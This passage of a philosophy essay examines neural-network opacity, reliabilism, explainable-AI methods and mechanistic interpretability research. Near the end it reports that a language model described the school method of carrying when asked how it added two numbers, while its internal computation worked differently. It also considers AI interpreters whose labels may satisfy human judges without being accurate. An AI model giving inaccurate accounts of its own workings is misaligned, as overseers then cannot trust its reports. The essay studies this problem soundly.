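Durán could mean that the missing theory is evidence against reliability. The network did well on these photographs but might fail on others, since nothing we know connects the shape of a mouth with breaking the law. This is a good objection, and it fits his account of reliability as a tendency to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases. But he also says that Wu and Zhang would lack justification however accurately their network classified photographs. If he means accuracy across every appropriate case, then justification must require something besides reliability, and his view is no longer purely reliabilist.

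Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that justification also depends on who reads the output. They describe a rescue robot whose screen may show "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable belief in another, so testing the software alone cannot establish that its users' beliefs are justified.

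### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys came to think that reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. In a 2020 talk that Durán discusses, he argued that the severity of errors matters as well as their number. Some errors are too rare to change a system's success rate noticeably but so bad that people should stop calling the system reliable. He called these statistically insignificant but serious errors. Durán's example is a face-recognition program with an excellent record of identifying suspects that then names an innocent person.

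Suppose such a program makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 searches, so it is right 99.9% of the time. One more mistake would lower its accuracy only to 99.899%, even if that mistake sent someone to prison. A reliabilist who looks only at the overall rate has no reason to react to it.

Part of the problem is that the overall accuracy rate doesn't measure how reliable a reported match is. If the program correctly reports no match in 99,800 of the searches, correctly reports a match in 100, and wrongly reports a match in the other 100, it is still 99.9% accurate, but half of the 200 people it names are innocent. A detective believes that the named person is the suspect because the program reported a match, so the relevant process is right only half the time. A reliabilist can accept this without giving up the theory.

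However, choosing a better rate doesn't remove the objection. If the program reported 10,000 matches and only one was wrong, beliefs formed from its matches would be 99.99% reliable, but the one innocent person would still be in serious trouble. Humphreys could also reply that a bizarre mistake is evidence about how the system works. In a well-known case that Durán mentions, an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. One such error barely affects the success rate, but once people know the cause, they have reason to doubt the classifier's result for every picture with snow in it.

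In his reply, Durán proposes distinguishing random errors from systematic ones by running the program again under similar conditions. If it makes the same serious error twice, the error is probably systematic. If the error was random, it was bad luck, and people may still call the program reliable.

For systematic errors, his advice depends on what was wrong with the evidence for reliability:

- The evidence may hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition program that worked well before the COVID-19 pandemic may fail when people wear masks. Users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or developers adapt the program.
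- The evidence may be of the wrong kind, as with Wu and Zhang's facial measurements. Users must then replace it when better evidence becomes available.
- Evidence may be missing. The American program NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here Durán relies on doctors and scientists to question the output, and he allows their judgement to override the other evidence.

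The test for random errors is of little use for most image classifiers. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same picture, so it will repeat nearly all its mistakes. For a language model, which usually chooses its words partly at random, the test can make a permanent fault look like a random error. Such a fault may produce a terrible answer once in a thousand attempts, and a second run will probably not show it. Some processes cannot be run again. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, failed about 37 seconds after launch because software that had worked on Ariane 4 could not store a larger number. When a reviewer raised this case, Durán answered that it was a case of the wrong kind of evidence, not bad luck.

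His advice to suspend trust when conditions change is more convincing, but it assumes that users can tell which changes matter. Anyone can see a mask, but it is harder to foresee a case like the one Koskinen (2023) describes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, where researchers printed a small colourful patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. Nobody is entirely sure why the patch works. If people don't know which features a network uses, they don't know when its past success will stop being a good guide to its future performance. Opacity therefore still matters to a reliabilist, because it makes reliability harder to establish outside the tested conditions.

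Ruling out rare errors by testing alone also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than one reported match in 10,000 is false, testers would need about 30,000 consecutive correct matches, all from cases like those the police will meet. If they could inspect the process, they might find a fault much sooner.

Durán is right, though, that Humphreys's standard is too strict if a single serious error always ends justified trust, since human witnesses and doctors make serious errors too. Schmidt and Blatt suggest a better way to account for severity: when more is at stake, a higher rate of true beliefs should be required for reliability. In their familiar example, someone remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a mistake would cost a small fine, we may say the person knows this, but if it would be disastrous, we expect them to check. Philosophers who deny that practical stakes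 affect knowledge can still say that the detective should have stronger evidence before making an arrest, so the serious errors count at least against acting on a match.

### Responsibility and control

Scientists also depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Koskinen argues that computational reliabilism doesn't explain how science manages this dependence. According to a widely held view in the philosophy of science, large collaborations need trust, not just reliance. Trusting a colleague differs from relying on a rope because a colleague can betray us and we can hold them responsible. On this view, scientists who use an instrument they don't understand trust the people who designed it and do understand it. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque network, so scientists who use one have nobody to trust in this way. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice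 well but leave out responsibility.

This objection depends on how much a responsible person has to know. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, and the people who tested and sold it could still answer for their claims. Similarly, developers can answer for a network's tests and for the uses they recommend. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to take on part of this responsibility. Developers would tell them the main design choices, the problems they expect and the precautions they have taken, and the certifiers would assess the system together with its trained users.

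Certifiers would answer only part of the objection. Koskinen also points out that research involves value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer cases. Developers can choose that balance for a network as a whole, but training may produce other trade-offs that nobody chose or noticed. An institution cannot give anyone's reasons for these trade-offs, although it can promise to look for them.

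Ratti thinks Humphreys overstates how much control scientists lose. The cancer researchers he discusses do keep a form of control by checking the tumour types a network identifies against other measurements. But this works only in fields where such measurements are possible and researchers have time to make them.

### Independent tests and machine-checked proofs

Opacity does least harm when a network only suggests an idea that people then test in another way. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses the traditional distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. In one of his examples, from knot theory, researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25%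 by chance. By measuring which inputs mattered most, they narrowed the search to three geometric quantities and formulated a conjecture. After finding counterexamples, they revised the conjecture and proved the new version. The proof does not mention the network, so a mathematician who reads it does not need to know how the network made its predictions.

Duede's other example is predicting where earthquake aftershocks will occur. The best existing theory scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a neural network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities they had not thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. They could then defend an improved theory on physical grounds and by the theory's own predictions.

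Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when scientists treat the output itself as the finding. Opacity can also hinder discovery. If a network consistently fails to produce one kind of hypothesis, researchers may neglect that kind, and testing the hypotheses it does produce will not reveal the omission.

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the independent testing as well. In 1977, Appel and Haken reduced proving the four-colour theorem to checking 1,834 graphs, which took a computer more than a month. Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is empirical, because it depends on the reliability of a machine. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side with the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma may use it without first testing her memory, unless she has reason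 to doubt it. Likewise, the program carried out reasoning that Appel and Haken understood, and at any moment they could in principle say which graph it was checking and how.

A neural network that had never misclassified a graph would give only inductive support for the theorem, because nobody would know what reasoning, if any, it had carried out. But suppose a network writes out a proof in a formal language, too long for any person to read. Duede and Davey argue that people can still gain mathematical knowledge from it by running a proof checker, a program that confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. The knowledge then comes from the checker, whose method people understand, and how the network found the proof does not matter.

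This case is the clearest counterexample to the premise that justification requires surveying. No human can survey the network, the proof or every step of the checker's run, so all three are essentially epistemically opaque in Humphreys's sense. Yet people have excellent reason to believe the theorem. They can accept that they know it even if they agree with Tymoczko that the knowledge is empirical.

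Researchers already use such checks on proofs that AI systems write. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. When Lean accepts a proof, readers don't have to follow its steps, but they still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the original problem. If a proof is written only in ordinary prose, somebody has to check the argument itself.

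Most uses of neural networks have no equivalent of Lean. Lean can check a formal proof because the proof contains everything a checker needs and mathematicians agree on the rules in advance. A diagnosis does not follow from the pixels of a scan by agreed rules, and whether it is true depends on the patient's body. Doctors may be able to check it with a biopsy, but if they did this for every patient, the network would save them little work. When a program predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, a court that refuses release may never learn whether the prediction was right. People then have to judge the network by its record in other cases, and they need some reason to think the new case is similar.

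## Explanation and interpretability as remedies for opacity

A network's good track record can justify belief in its output without explaining that output. In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys gave up the demand for transparency and proposed that people instead improve opaque models by trial and error, treating the link between a model and its solutions as a black box. Physicists had already done something similar. According to an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), they used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity from many random samples, even though these simulations were inscrutable in practice.

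Creel thinks it is too early to give up on transparency. She accepts that complex computation will always be partly opaque, but argues that one of her three kinds of transparency may be enough for a given task. At the Large Hadron Collider, detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100. When physicists there considered using deep learning to choose which collisions to keep, some objected because they wanted to be able to check how the software chose.

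She gives two reasons why they are right to want this. First, on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, to explain something is to identify its parts and how they affect one another, and inputs and outputs alone do not show this. Second, transparency helps people find artefacts, which are results that come from a fault in the system and not from the thing under study. The second reason is stronger because scientists often have no way to check a result other than by examining the system. The first is weaker because a physicist usually wants to explain collisions, not software, and Duede's aftershock example shows that an opaque network can lead scientists to a good explanation of nature. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise separates understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs from understanding how its outputs relate to the world.

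### LIME and DeepDream

Creel's first case is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It explains one decision at a time. Suppose a network refuses a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different salary here and a different debt there, and runs the network on each. It then looks for a simple linear model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

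Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) is a weight that increases with z's similarity to the original application. LIME outputs the few features that matter most in g.

The small network with two inputs illustrates such reports if we let the inputs take any value between 0 and 1. When both inputs are near 0, the output is exactly x₁ + x₂, so LIME would report that each input raises it. When both are near 1, the output is exactly 2 − x₁ − x₂, so LIME would report that each input lowers it. Both reports are correct, but you couldn't learn from either that the network detects whether exactly one input is on. The report also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. If LIME gave equal weight to copies from the whole range, the two effects would cancel, and it would report that neither input makes any difference.

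In Creel's medical example, a network diagnoses flu by weighing hundreds or thousands of small factors. LIME then gives the doctor a short list: sneeze, headache, no fatigue. Creel counts this as a limited form of functional transparency, because it shows which features mattered to this diagnosis. A doctor might notice an absurd feature, such as a toe injury in a diagnosis of short-sightedness. But the network itself never builds a list of symptoms, and the list would not help an engineer find a fault inside the network.

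Her second case is DeepDream, a Google tool for showing what an image classifier has learned. As Creel describes the method, researchers started with random noise, made two random changes, kept whichever version the network scored as closer to "dumbbell", and repeated this many times. The final pictures showed dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps of people lifting them. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training images had an arm attached. They could not easily find the neurons responsible, because many neurons each respond to slightly different aspects of the image. Creel says researchers with this kind of problem usually retrain the network, perhaps with pictures of dumbbells on their own.

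Creel classes this as run transparency, because the researchers learned something about their training data from it. That fits only if training counts as a run. The pictures also show what the trained network responds to, which seems closer to knowledge of the algorithm it has learned. She is right that calling the arms an error was partly a decision about what a dumbbell is, since someone looking for photographs of people exercising might have left them in.

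### Zerilli's defence of explainable AI

LIME belongs to explainable AI, a field whose methods often approximate a network instead of describing how it works. Zerilli argues that this is broadly the right approach when the aim is to judge a decision:

1. People judge human decisions by the decision-maker's reasons, which they express as beliefs and desires, without an account of the brain.
2. When a machine takes over a human's role, people should judge its decisions by the same standard, unless they have a special reason not to.
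3. Explanations of a machine's decisions can have the same form, and can be accurate enough to predict what the machine will do.
4. Therefore, such explanations are often enough for judging whether a machine's decision is justified.

To support the first premise, Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. The public could ask for scans of the councillors' brains, but it would learn more from hearing that most of them wanted to protect the local parks. He adds that a full account of every neuron would obscure this reason with detail.

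The second premise is the weakest. Zerilli thinks parity is fair because human brains and neural networks are both too complex to explain part by part. But we may accept a judge's stated reasons partly because we cannot examine the judge's brain and experiment on it, as engineers can with a network. If engineers can learn more about a machine with reasonable effort, it's not clear why the limits of what we know about people should set the standard for explaining machines.

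The third premise relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Zerilli means that a network's learned generalisations can play the role of beliefs in an explanation, not that networks literally have beliefs. Suppose a parole program's "beliefs" include the rule that offenders over 21 whose crimes rate above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high-risk, while everyone else is low-risk. Anyone can then predict that the program will classify an 18-year-old with a crime rated 7 as low-risk. In the husky case, LIME revealed that the network was treating snow as a sign of a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason without knowing more about the network.

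An explanation can predict a decision correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. Zerilli considers a program that never receives a prisoner's race but uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the program's scores well. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it would draw attention to the correlation. That would help someone studying discrimination, but a prisoner preparing an appeal needs to know which facts the program used. Zerilli himself says that the cited factors must have been "in fact operative". When two factors nearly always occur together, successful prediction cannot show which one the program used, so someone has to change one while keeping the other fixed to find out.

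There is also evidence that short explanations do little to help people predict a system's output. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez describes a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. The maps helped people very little in predicting the output for new images. In another experiment, people who saw a system's rules got better at naming the deciding factor in its advice, but no better at predicting its advice in new situations. People who saw only counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the advice) improved at neither.

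Zerilli can accept these results, since unreliable prediction is one of his own grounds for demanding a deeper explanation. He also wants deeper explanations of very simple systems, whose outputs hardly resemble decisions, of malfunctions that engineers need to repair, and of correlations that nobody understands. For example, a program may find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well. This is probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively, and a doctor who took the correlation at face value might withhold the treatment that saves them. Given these exceptions, Zerilli's conclusion is believable for decisions with a few clear reasons, but he has not shown that most decisions of large networks are like that.

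### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should avoid opacity by using models that are interpretable from the start, such as short lists of rules. She writes that explanations that approximate another model "must be wrong" (quoted by Páez). If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use it instead of the original.

This argument works against an explanation that is supposed to reproduce all of a network's outputs, but it doesn't show that every explanation is false. The explanation "the snow made the difference" may be completely true of one picture, even though nobody could use it to classify other pictures.

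Rudin's practical argument is better. She denies that interpretable models are always less accurate. She and her colleagues predicted the risk of stroke with a short list of if-then rules, which performed about as well as support vector machines and not much worse than random forests. The list made its own predictions from patients' data, so it supports Rudin's proposal to do without complex models, although Páez presents it as a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complex one. For image recognition and translation, however, many developers believe that deep networks are much more accurate. If they are right, following her proposal there would greatly reduce accuracy.

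### Idealised explanations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, states the objection to these methods more carefully. In this version, the explanation probably provides no significant understanding because the explanation model computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different outputs. Other critics had gone further and called the result "ersatz understanding".

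Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientists regularly learn from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as though its molecules did not attract one another, which they do. Scientists have a more accurate equation, but students still learn about gases from the simple one. Fleisher thinks LIME has the same advantages. It is simple enough to follow, it sets the influence of some features to zero to show that they can be ignored, and it picks out the pattern people care about from a huge number of others. A loan applicant, for example, would rather hear about a small rise in income that would change the result than about every unit in the network.

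The comparison with the ideal gas law answers the objection in principle, but a physicist knows roughly when the law fails, while a loan applicant doesn't know how far to trust LIME's linear model. A physicist also knows that the law's assumption of no attraction between molecules is deliberately false, but an applicant who sees that the linear model gives debt a weight of zero may conclude that debt never matters. Fleisher concedes that different methods often identify different features as the most important for the same decision, so many current explanations may be poorly supported.

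Whether a simplified account of a network counts as knowledge depends on what people take it to mean. People can know only what is true, so nobody can know that a network adds up three symptoms if it doesn't. But someone can know that a linear model gives the same output as the network on 95% of similar cases, or that removing the snow from a photo would have changed its label. People can test both claims by running the network.

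Páez prefers to ask about understanding, which he thinks does not require strict truth. In his view, people understand a system if they can use what they have learned, for example to predict it, repair it or say what would have happened in other circumstances. A surrogate need only be "true enough" for the purpose, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He favours surrogates that cover the whole model, such as decision trees, because a list of important features does not show how the features are connected. His account has the merit of being testable, but the rules in the experiment he cites did not help people predict new cases, so by his own standard those people had gained little understanding.

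### Mechanistic interpretability

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that much explainable AI research explains systems piece by piece without showing how they work as a whole. They recommend mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to find the algorithms inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions.

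In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons usually take part in several unrelated tasks, so they trained a replacement model that approximates parts of the original with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of the features that contributed to the next word, remove the minor ones, and group features with similar meanings.

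When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas in the graph appeared to activate features for Texas, which then combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph described a replacement model and might not match the original, so they tested it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it output "Sacramento". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the process.

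These tests are stronger evidence than a successful prediction because the researchers changed the supposed cause and watched the effect. They also labelled the features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Some of the agreement is automatic because their technique holds the earlier layers at chosen values, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

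In another case, the model correctly added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another computed its last digit, which must be 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add by a different process.

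The charge that a tidy explanation may not describe how the network reached its answer is therefore correct in at least this case. Zerilli remarks that machine-learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so people may assume good faith, but he was writing about classifiers, which do not explain themselves in words. A language model's explanation can be false without any intention to deceive, so good faith would not be enough.

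Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model leaves gaps, which appear in the graphs as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and it doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words rather than others. If the method found nothing dangerous in a model, they would count this as only weak evidence that the model was safe. These results come from the tools of early 2025 and a model much weaker than today's. With the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), outside researchers can draw such graphs for models whose weights are public.

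### Understanding without surveying

If the relevant elements in Humphreys's 2009 definition are the individual operations, interpretability work does not make a network less essentially opaque, because labelling the features does not reduce the number of operations a person would have to know.

But people can understand a computation without surveying it. Suppose a computer adds all the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one at a time. No human could check every addition. Yet anyone who knows that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, and knows why, can say what the answer must be and how it would change if the computer stopped earlier. Beisbart's Susan was in the opposite position, because she knew every step but did not understand the result. The formula explains what the run was for and why it should end as it does, though it does not prove that the computer made no mistake in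 this run.

If the relevant elements are what the features do and how they combine, mechanistic interpretability has already reduced the opacity. The experiments revealed that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, which nobody had known before. This was epistemic opacity in Humphreys's weaker sense, since human nature evidently did not prevent people from discovering the step. The unexplained prompts don't show whether the remaining opacity is essential, because better tools may explain some of them.

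It is harder to say whether people could ever know all the relevant features. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They recognise that this depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the assumption that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. The trillion additions have a short formula, but a network may have no equally short description. Lindsey and colleagues report that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems to describe the model faithfully, even for simple prompts. If no accurate summary is much shorter, the features, like the additions, will be essentially opaque because there are too many for a human being to survey.

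The word "feature" is still vague, as Lindsey and colleagues admit, so researchers cannot yet say what share of a network they have explained. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) proposes that philosophers help clarify the field's concepts, and "feature" seems a good one to start with.

### AI systems as interpreters

People are unlikely to label all the features by hand. The replacement model has 30 million, and someone who labelled one a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 170 years to finish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore treats automating such research as a problem of its own, and an AI system is the obvious candidate for the work.

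Humphreys defined opacity relative to an agent, so a network might be less opaque to an AI interpreter than to people. That alone would not make it less opaque to people. They would learn about the network only through the interpreter's output, and the interpreter would itself be opaque. A short, correct account that they could follow would help them understand the network better, but if the account was too long to follow, they would be relying on the interpreter much as they had relied on the network.

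The interpreter's opacity need not matter if people can test its output, as they can with a formal proof. They can test a label such as "Texas" by checking whether the feature responds to new passages about Texas and whether suppressing it changes the model's answers. But these tests only sample the feature's behaviour, whereas a sound proof checker verifies every step, so a label that passes a thousand tests may still fail in an unusual context. People's confidence in millions of automatic labels would therefore have to rest on the interpreter's track record, which is the kind of justification computational reliabilism offers.

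The addition example is a reason to be careful with that record. An interpreter that has learned from human explanations may produce the labels people expect, and human judges may approve them because they sound right. Interventions are a better test, since a false account of how the model adds will predict the wrong effect when researchers suppress one of the routes. A second AI system could run these tests on a large scale, but the two systems might make the same mistakes if they had learned from the same data. Researchers would still need to check a random sample themselves, including cases where the two systems agree.
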